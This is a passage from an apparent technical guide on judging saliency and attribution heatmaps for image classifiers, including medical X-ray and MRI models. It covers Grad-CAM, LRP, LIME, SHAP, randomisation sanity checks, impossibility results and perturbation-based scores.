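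1. Calculate how the category's score would change with each value in each feature map, and average these gradients over the Z positions of the grid: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij.
2. Add up the feature maps with these averages as weights, and replace negative results with zero: L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).
3. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

The heatmap marks where the network detected patterns that, on average, raise the category's score. The second step removes evidence against the category. The heatmap is also coarse, because the grid in the main experiments had 14 by 14 cells, and ResNet-50's last grid has only 7 by 7, each standing for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The blob's smooth outline comes from enlarging the grid and carries no information about the network.

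An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers distinguished less well between categories. They reported that the last layer's map for "cat" highlighted only the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog. However, *CASE* (2025) compared Grad-CAM maps for a network's two highest-scoring categories, and these can look alike, as Rudin's maps for a husky and a flute do. An assessor should therefore ask for the second category's map as well.

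### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method, LRP for short, that works like bookkeeping. It starts with the category's score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. Let z_ij be the amount that unit i contributed to the sum in unit j of the next layer, which is its output times the connecting weight. One common rule for passing the relevance R backwards is

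R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (Σ_i′ z_i′j + ε · sign(Σ_i′ z_i′j)) ] · R_j

where the small number ε prevents division by zero. The guiding principle is conservation. As *What is relevant in a text document?* puts it into practice, the relevances in every layer add up to the score:

Σ_pixels R = … = Σ_j R_j = f(x)

Suppose a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum. With ε = 0, the inputs receive 6 and 2, so all the relevance is conserved. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* set ε to 1 in the classification layer, which makes conservation only approximate. In the example, the inputs would then receive 4.8 and 1.6, and a fifth of the relevance would be lost.

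An LRP heatmap normally has signs. Red pixels contributed to the category and blue ones counted against it. The map describes how the score came together inside one particular network, and this has drawn an objection. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every possible input:

f₁ = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

f₂ = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

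At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. The rule above, with ε = 0, assigns the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect of LRP. The networks differ only in the point at which they subtract 1. No assessor would care about that difference, though one might want to know about other differences in the steps by which two networks reach the same answers.

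### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods for ordinary classifiers need no access to the network's interior. They change the image and record what happens to the output. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this in the most direct way, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes. They covered part of the image with a grey patch, noted the network's confidence in the correct category, and moved the patch along. The occlusion score of a region P is

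O(P) = f(x) − f(x with P covered)

Occlusion measures how much the network's score would drop if one region of the image disappeared and everything else stayed. The grey patch that covers the region is the baseline, and its colour can affect the scores. A standard image takes 169 runs of the network when the patch is 32 by 32 pixels and moves 16 pixels at a time. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their Grad-CAM maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took a small fraction of the computation.

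LIME comes from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who also trained the faulty wolf classifier. The software divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour and texture, and hides random selections of them. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the network's score from the list of visible patches. If z_i is 1 when patch i is visible and 0 when it is hidden, the software chooses the coefficients β that minimise

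Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − β₀ − Σ_i β_i z_i)²

where x_z is the partly hidden image and π(z) gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. The heatmap colours each patch according to its β_i, which estimates how much the patch adds to the score on average over many partly hidden versions of the picture. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the network near this one image.

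SHAP, from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features join one at a time in some order, and each receives the change in score that its arrival causes. The Shapley value is the average over all n! possible orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_orders [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S contains the features that joined before i, and v(S) is the network's output when only those features are present. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the full image and the empty one. Fifty superpixels can join in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so software estimates the average from a sample. The most common version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with a special choice of weights.

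The definition does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Software can replace missing features with values from a baseline, or average over realistic images that match the visible part. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring patches of a photograph are not. A region's "Shapley value" is therefore not fully defined unless the report specifies the version.

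### A lesion and a hospital tag

A second small function shows how much the choice of method can matter to an assessor:

f(a, b) = max(a, b)

Let a be the strength of a lesion on an X-ray and b the strength of a hospital tag in the corner. The network outputs 1, meaning disease, if either is present. On a sick patient's tagged X-ray, a = b = 1, so the output is 1. In the baseline, a = b = 0.

Occlusion gives both the lesion and the tag a score of 0, because the output stays at 1 when only one of them is covered. Shapley values average each cue's contribution over the two orders in which the cues can be added. The first cue added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each cue's average is 1/2.

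From the blank occlusion map, an assessor might conclude that the tag is harmless and approve the network. It would then report disease in every healthy patient whose X-ray carries the tag, since f(0, 1) = 1. The Shapley values do reveal that the tag plays a part, but they invite a different mistake. An assessor might think that the tag supplies half the evidence, so that the network still needs a lesion to reach a full score. A comparison with min(a, b), a network that needs both cues, shows why the values do not support this:

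| Method | Either cue is enough: max(a, b) | Both cues are needed: min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one cue at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same whether or not the tag alone can mislead the network. Occlusion scores differ between the two cases, but readers can interpret them correctly only if they know that scores of zero for both cues can mean that either cue is sufficient on its own.

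Gradients do worse if the tag is slightly weaker than the lesion, say a = 1 and b = 0.9. Only the larger cue then determines the output, so both the plain gradient and integrated gradients assign 1 to the lesion and 0 to the tag. This heatmap looks perfect, but the network still returns 0.9 for a healthy patient with the tag.

Running the network on all four combinations of lesion and tag would answer the question. Twenty regions have over a million combinations, so the methods condense them into one number per region. An assessor who already suspects the tag can avoid the problem by pasting it onto a healthy patient's X-ray, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a photographer's tag onto a picture of a car.

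### Attention maps for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and, in each layer, updates its description of every patch with a weighted mixture of all the others. These weights are called attention. The network makes its prediction from an extra item, the classification token, which collects information from the patches. Because the network already computes attention, developers can draw it as a heatmap with almost no extra computation.

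Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several such maps on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. The simplest map displays how much attention the classification token pays to each patch in the last layer. Since earlier layers have already mixed the patches together, another method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention tables A of all L layers:

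Rollout = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1, where Â = (A + I)/2

The identity matrix I accounts for the information that each patch carries forward unchanged.

Both maps estimate where in the image the network gathered information, but not how that information affected its output. A patch that counted strongly against cancer can be as bright as one that counted for it, and the map is the same whether the user asks about "malignant" or "benign". Newer variants weight the attention by the gradient of a chosen category's score, which makes the map specific to that category.

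In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues display, all the category-specific maps highlight the lesion. In their example without a lesion, the maps vary much more. Two examples prove little, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. But heatmaps in general have difficulty explaining a correct all-clear, because it depends on something being absent, and there is no obvious place to mark an absence.

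### What the assessor should record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attribution scores. They offer it as a suggestion, and it is not an agreed standard. For a heatmap that accompanies an image classifier, an assessor needs at least the following:

- The method and its settings, such as the LRP rule or the number of samples for SHAP. Methods that sample at random also need the random seed, without which nobody can reproduce the exact map.
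- The layer, for Grad-CAM and its relatives.
- The baseline, or whatever the software put in place of hidden regions.
- The output category, and whether the method explained its score or its confidence. Confidence in one category can rise merely because the scores of the others fall, as Simonyan and colleagues noted.
- Any smoothing, and the size of the regions that received scores.
- The colour scale, including whether the software removed signs, cut off low values or stretched each map to its own maximum.

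If the software scales each heatmap to its own maximum, a prediction with hardly any evidence behind it gets as bright a red spot as one with a lot. Colours can also change meaning between neighbouring pictures. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, the evidence for a category is red in the Grad-CAM panels but blue in the occlusion panels.

### When methods disagree

To find out how often this variety causes trouble, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results conflicted. The data scientists considered two explanations to disagree if the most important features differed, or if those features had a different order or opposite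 signs.

The researchers then measured agreement among six methods. For images, they used a standard ImageNet classifier and 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Both numbers can be misleading. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to partly hidden images, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. Two pixel maps can highlight the same object but rank the thousands of pixels inside it quite differently, so they might look more alike than their correlation suggests.

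How people resolved the conflicts is more worrying. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about criminal defendants and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the participants' reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

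Some of this disagreement is harmless. Sarpong and Commey argue that a gradient map and a set of Shapley values measure different quantities, so they need not match. Before treating a conflict as real, they would check that both methods explain the same output over the same regions, treat missing features alike, use the same baseline, and have used enough samples. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method hides features and how it credits features that act together. The lesion and the tag are an example of the second. An assessor can use this to understand why two maps differ, but still needs to know which quantity matters for the decision to choose between them.

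Elangovan and Ting (2026) show that the choice can also change conclusions about whole networks. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, they trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories and measured how much each network's heatmaps moved during the later part of training. They used 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both before and after this period. Their measure was the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once.

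| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both variants of Grad-CAM, but a different network has the most stable explanations under each. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which overstates the change, since only the top two networks swap places and ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. They are still right to warn that a vendor could report whichever method makes its product look better, so they want submissions to regulators to name the attribution method and to base claims of stability on more than one.

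*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between explanations as a source of insight into the network and argues for visual tools that help people find out why two explanations differ. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains networks so that different explanation methods agree more often. That would spare an assessor from having to choose between methods, but methods can agree and still be wrong, as the plain gradient and integrated gradients were about the weaker hospital tag.

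## Testing whether a heatmap depends on the network

Agreement between attribution methods does not show that any of them is right, so an assessor needs a way to test each method by itself. Nobody has a set of correct heatmaps for comparison, because making one would require knowing what the network relies on. But anybody can check that a method at least draws a different heatmap when the network's weights are destroyed, since the weights hold what the network learned in training. If the heatmap stays the same, it contains no information about what the network learned.

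*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of this requirement. One scrambles the weights of a trained network, and the other trains a network on wrong labels. In both, the researchers measured how much the heatmaps changed.

### Scrambling the weights

The first test replaces the weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, with a new heatmap after each step. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. They also tried scrambling one layer at a time, with similar results. Besides the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, they tested three other methods:

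- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every unit on the way back, which gives crisp, detailed maps.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

They measured the rank correlation between the pixel values of the heatmaps from before and after, once with the signs and once without. They also compared small patches of the maps, using structural similarity (SSIM), and the directions of the edges in them. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero when they compared gradient-based heatmaps with random noise, so a heatmap that had changed completely should score about zero.

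Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, so these methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights.

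With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization. The correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when signs were ignored, but when signs were included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looked only at the shape of the highlighting would not have noticed that the network no longer worked.

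### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues assigned the training labels at random and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. Such a network has memorised its labels and does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its heatmaps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
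|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed substantially | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed substantially | Changed, with more scattered highlighting |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs changed, outline remained | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Did not change | Changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit |

They warn that an analyst could take an integrated gradients map from the memorising network for a genuine explanation.

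### Why some heatmaps redraw the image

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training, yet its pictures looked strikingly like the guided backpropagation maps. It also tends to highlight the object in a photograph, because objects have outlines. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the object will therefore find the picture convincing.

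Gradient × input heatmaps can look similar for different networks because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the last two belong to a white digit on a black background. Gradients of 0.7, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.9 give scores of 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.9. Gradients of −0.3, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4 give scores of 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.4. The digit appears both times, although every gradient has changed sign. Integrated gradients with a black baseline have the same weakness.

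Plain gradients can also trace edges. In a network with a single layer of units that each take a 3-by-3 patch of pixels as input, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Across an even area such as a clear sky, the same pattern of activity repeats, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the weights are random.

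Guided backpropagation goes further and partly reconstructs the image. Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel showed this mathematically in 2018, under certain conditions, for guided backpropagation and an older relative called DeconvNet. A single layer with many random sets of weights w₁, w₂, … illustrates why. Unit k is active only if its weights resemble the image patch x, in the sense that w_k · x is positive. If only positive signals travel back, the heatmap is roughly a sum of the weights of the active units:

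Σ_{active k} w_k ≈ c · x, with c > 0

Each of these sets of weights has a component that points towards x. Those components add up while the rest mostly cancel out, so the result resembles the patch regardless of what the network has learned. An ordinary gradient also carries negative signals back, which prevents this build-up.

Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf found a related fault in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). For many methods that modify the backward pass, including versions of LRP, the heatmap barely depends on the later layers, which determine the network's choice of category. Suppose each layer has two units and relevance is always positive. Each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, after three layers 50.4% is on the left and 49.6% on the right. If it starts on the right, the shares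 are reversed. The starting point has almost no effect after three layers, and real networks have many more, so the heatmaps for two different categories can look nearly the same.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) replaced the weights in the last three feed-forward layers of an ImageNet classifier with random numbers. Heatmaps from a variant called SplitLRP still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

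### Why a faithful heatmap can score badly

Researchers soon questioned whether the test treats every method fairly. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, pointed out that their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had distorted the results. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, a trained network and a random one both have only the digit to respond to. They therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient. It highlighted the relevant object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.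 So guided backpropagation does depend on some of what a network learns, at least in simple tasks like these.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more general problem, which is that scrambling the weights can rank methods differently from a perturbation test. The perturbation test blurs the regions that a heatmap marks and records how far the output falls. On three ImageNet classifiers, guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in the scrambling test. In the perturbation test, it and several versions of LRP did substantially better than those three.

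Part of the explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. For two heatmaps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch, σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps and C is a small constant. If a method produced pure static, two of its maps would have a covariance of about zero, and SSIM would be close to zero too. The method would pass with an excellent score although its heatmaps were worthless. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage in this test.

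Scrambling the top of a network also leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank in both cases. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for this, assuming random weights centred on zero. Suppose one group of units is three times as active as another group of the same size. When the stronger group's total contribution to a unit in the next layer is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 10% of the time.

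Scrambling a layer can also have little effect in networks such as ResNet, because their skip connections copy signals past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 categories remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The network had changed little, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little too. They accept that a heatmap should depend on the weights, but would use the test only to check whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Their own perturbation test is flawed because it feeds the network unnatural images.

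These arguments affect how to read newer results. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested two methods on a crop-disease classifier, using 40 pictures from its apple categories. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original heatmaps.

| Part of the network scrambled | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
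| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from the structure of the image rather than from what the classifier learned. It therefore advises caution about SmoothGrad's better record of locating the diseased spots. But a map that came mainly from the image would have persisted after the whole network was scrambled, and this one did not. The high values in the first two rows may instead reflect learned weights in the earlier layers, which were still intact. Grad-CAM also has an advantage in the first row because it weights its feature maps by gradients that pass through the final layer.

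### What passing proves

A method can pass this test for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input by letting all the categories compete for each pixel and keeping only the pixels that the chosen category wins. When the researchers randomized only the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, the modified method's heatmap went almost blank, while ordinary gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird. With a random final layer, 1,000 categories compete on equal terms, so any one of them wins very few pixels. The method would therefore pass even if the pixels it keeps for a trained network were not the ones the network uses.

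Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient. A clear failure is a good reason not to use a method to find faults in a network, provided that the scrambling changed the network's behaviour. A pass removes one objection to the method but does not protect against tampering, because people can alter heatmaps without changing the network's predictions.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions of the weight test intended to fix its flaws. The first averages each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before making the comparison, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods, and scrambles the network from the first layer upwards. Gradient methods did worse under this version, but removing the noise reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one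 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

Their second version avoids comparing two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values in a heatmap into bins and calculates the entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of values in bin i. Entropy is 0 if all the values fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly. The score is the relative rise in entropy after scrambling the whole network:

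(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

A random network's output is close to a random guess, so its heatmap should be more disordered than a trained network's. Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently the best. None came close to the disorder of a completely random map, and they conclude that all ten perform poorly in absolute terms. That may be too harsh, because a random network still processes a structured image and its heatmap need not be pure noise.

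*GNN-VIEW* (2026) checks more directly whether heatmaps just redraw the input. It compares heatmaps from a trained weather-forecasting network with those from five randomised copies, and compares both sets with the input. Integrated gradients and gradient × input did well in this test, though they had kept the outline of the bird in the photographs. An assessor should therefore run the test on the network and kind of images in question rather than rely on a method's general reputation.

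### The same score for opposite behaviour

A method could pass every version of these tests and still fail to answer the assessor's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, prove this for a group of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. The question is how the output would respond if one feature changed somewhat, for example whether a stronger hospital tag would raise the score for disease. The theorem applies under these conditions:

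- The method is complete: as with integrated gradients, its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole network.
- The baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does.
- The assessor knows only that the network belongs to a rich class of functions, one that can combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line pieces further away. Ordinary networks of reasonable size form such a class.

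Two small networks with one input show what goes wrong:

A(x) = x/2

B(x) = 1.5x − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Both networks return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since x is the only feature, a complete method must give it a score of 1 in both cases. But if x rises from 2 to 3, the output of A rises to 1.5, while that of B falls to 0.5. The score measures the total change in output between the baseline and the input, but the assessor wanted to know how the output changes near the input.

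The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the assessor uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let the specificity be the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favourable network in the class. Any rule that uses only the scores then satisfies

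specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof concerns the least favourable network, which training may not produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained images. They tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, which an assessor would rarely ask about. They do not show how well the methods would do for a larger region, such as a whole tag, although the proof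 does extend to groups of features.

The theorem leaves several ways to get an answer. If the network is linear, all the usual methods describe it correctly. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and in the example it would be +1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. For larger changes, the assessor can alter the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than a known rate L. To detect whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, n random trials succeed with a probability of at least

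1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. If ten pixels can all vary independently, it takes roughly 20,000 trials. Developers of ordinary networks can rarely guarantee a useful value of L, but an assessor who suspects a particular tag can test it by editing X-rays, without searching through every possible change.

### Correlated features and retrained networks

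*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, claims another limit. It applies to rankings of features by their overall importance to a network, not to heatmaps of single images. The preprint argues that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties: it reflects the particular network, it stays the same when developers retrain the network from a different random start, and it places every feature above or below every other. The preprint calls the last property completeness, but this differs from completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

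The preprint's central argument concerns two features that always have the same value in the data. One training run might produce a network that uses only the first feature, and another run a network that uses only the second. The two networks make identical predictions on such data, but a ranking that reflects each network must put the features in opposite orders, so it cannot also be stable across training runs. This follows directly from the assumption that retraining can produce both networks. The preprint reports that a computer has checked 305 of its theorems and lemmas, which shows that they follow from its assumptions but not that the assumptions hold for a given image classifier. It misdescribes the earlier theorem by stating that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

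Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features whose scores cannot be separated. This helps a researcher who wants to know which measurements matter for a prediction task in general. But a hospital installs one network, and if that network relies on the tag while half of the retrained ones rely on the lesion, the average does not show the assessor which cue the installed network uses. Rankings that differ between retrained models may correctly reflect that training settled on different cues each time, in which case the assessor has to examine the installed network again after every retraining.

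## Scoring heatmaps by altering the image

An attribution method can pass the randomisation tests and still mark the wrong regions. A perturbation test checks for this by removing the marked regions and measuring how much the output falls. Researchers use the scores to rank attribution methods, and some have asked whether they also indicate how good the network is.

### Ranking, removing and recording

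An early version of the test, pixel flipping, worked on black-and-white images and reversed the most important pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

1. Draw a heatmap for the category that the network predicts, and rank the regions of the image from the highest score to the lowest.
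2. Replace the top region with random colours, run the network on the altered image and record the output for that category.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the drops in output over all the steps, and then over all the images.

If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements, the score for one image is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

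AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve", equals the starting output minus the average output during the removal. Suppose three replacements take the output from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.2. The four values average 0.475, so the AOPC is 0.425. A ranking that left the most important region until last might give 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.2, with an AOPC of 0.21.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, together 15.7% of an image, with random colours. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated each replacement ten times with new colours. LRP scored highest on all three collections, ahead of DeconvNet and the plain gradient. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, although the test does not use LRP's rules. On one collection, the plain gradient did worse than a random ranking. The network had been trained on a different collection of scenes,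 and the researchers suggest that gradients are less informative on images unlike the training data. An attribution method that scores well at one hospital may therefore score badly at another, even with the same network.

Two related scores are now more common. The deletion score is the area under the curve, which is roughly the model's average output as the software removes regions, and a low score is good. For the insertion score, the software starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important regions first. A high score is good because it means a few regions were enough to bring the prediction back.

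### Lost evidence or a strange picture

A photograph with a hundred squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training data. If the network's confidence falls, the curve doesn't show whether the squares hid evidence the network was using or the network handles such strange pictures badly.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) as a way around this problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes how developers draw heatmaps for all the training images, remove the highest-ranked pixels and train a new network of the same design on what remains. Because this network was trained on images with gaps, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels held useful information. Several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking in this test.

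But ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one the hospital wants to install. If a classifier relies only on a hospital tag, a faithful heatmap marks the tag. Once the tags are removed, the retrained network can learn to recognise the lesions instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the faithful heatmap would get a bad score. ROAR also scores a method as a whole, not individual heatmaps, and requires another round of training for every level of removal.

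A later method called ROAD, for remove and debias, needs no retraining. The shape of a gap in the image can reveal the answer, as when a bird is removed so neatly that its silhouette remains. ROAD makes the gap harder to see by filling each missing pixel with a value calculated from its neighbours, plus a little noise.

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, applied ROAD to eight attribution methods on ImageNet photographs. SmoothGrad came last with a score of 0.447 (lower is better), compared with 0.201 for Grad-CAM. Blurring the SmoothGrad heatmaps improved the score to 0.185, which would have been enough for third place. Blurring a heatmap adds no information about the network, so SmoothGrad's poor score must have been due largely to the speckled texture of its maps, which scatters the removed pixels so that their neighbours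 can fill them in.

### One breast MRI classifier, four ways to remove a patch

Poolpol and colleagues show how much the method of removal can matter. Their dataset contains 1,022 scans of single breasts, of which they used 792 to train the transformer, 114 for validation and 116 to test the heatmaps. They compared seven attribution methods, five of which produce a separate map for each category, and removed patches in steps of 5% of the scan. They replaced the patches in four ways:

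- Black masking used a value ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans.
- White masking used a value equally far above the average.
- Minimum-intensity replacement used the darkest value in the scan itself.
- Attention masking left the scan unchanged but blocked the transformer from using the patch in its calculations.

The table gives deletion scores for a random ranking and three of the methods. Gradient attention rollout is the category-specific version of attention rollout, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

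| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The same heatmaps for the same network can look worthless or useful depending on how the image is masked. With black masking, they look worthless. Grad-CAM scores 0.347, hardly better than the 0.355 of a random ranking, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than chance. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 against 0.512 for a random ranking, which suggests that it finds patches that matter a great deal to this network.

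Most of the difference comes from the random ranking, whose score changed by 0.157 between black and attention masking, while Grad-CAM's changed by only 0.011. If the output no longer depended on the scan, confidence would average 0.333 across the three categories. The random score of 0.355 is close to that, so black patches must have ruined the prediction almost immediately wherever they were placed, and the test could no longer distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

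Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the soundest of the four because it removes the patch from the calculation entirely. This is a good argument, but a transformer trained only on complete images may still produce odd outputs when patches are missing. An ordinary convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has no attention to mask, so anyone assessing it has to choose a replacement value.

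Their figures support a weaker claim than their further conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are replaced. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the top two methods under all four replacements, within 0.010 of each other and with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM always comes last. The choice of replacement mainly affected whether any method appeared to beat chance.

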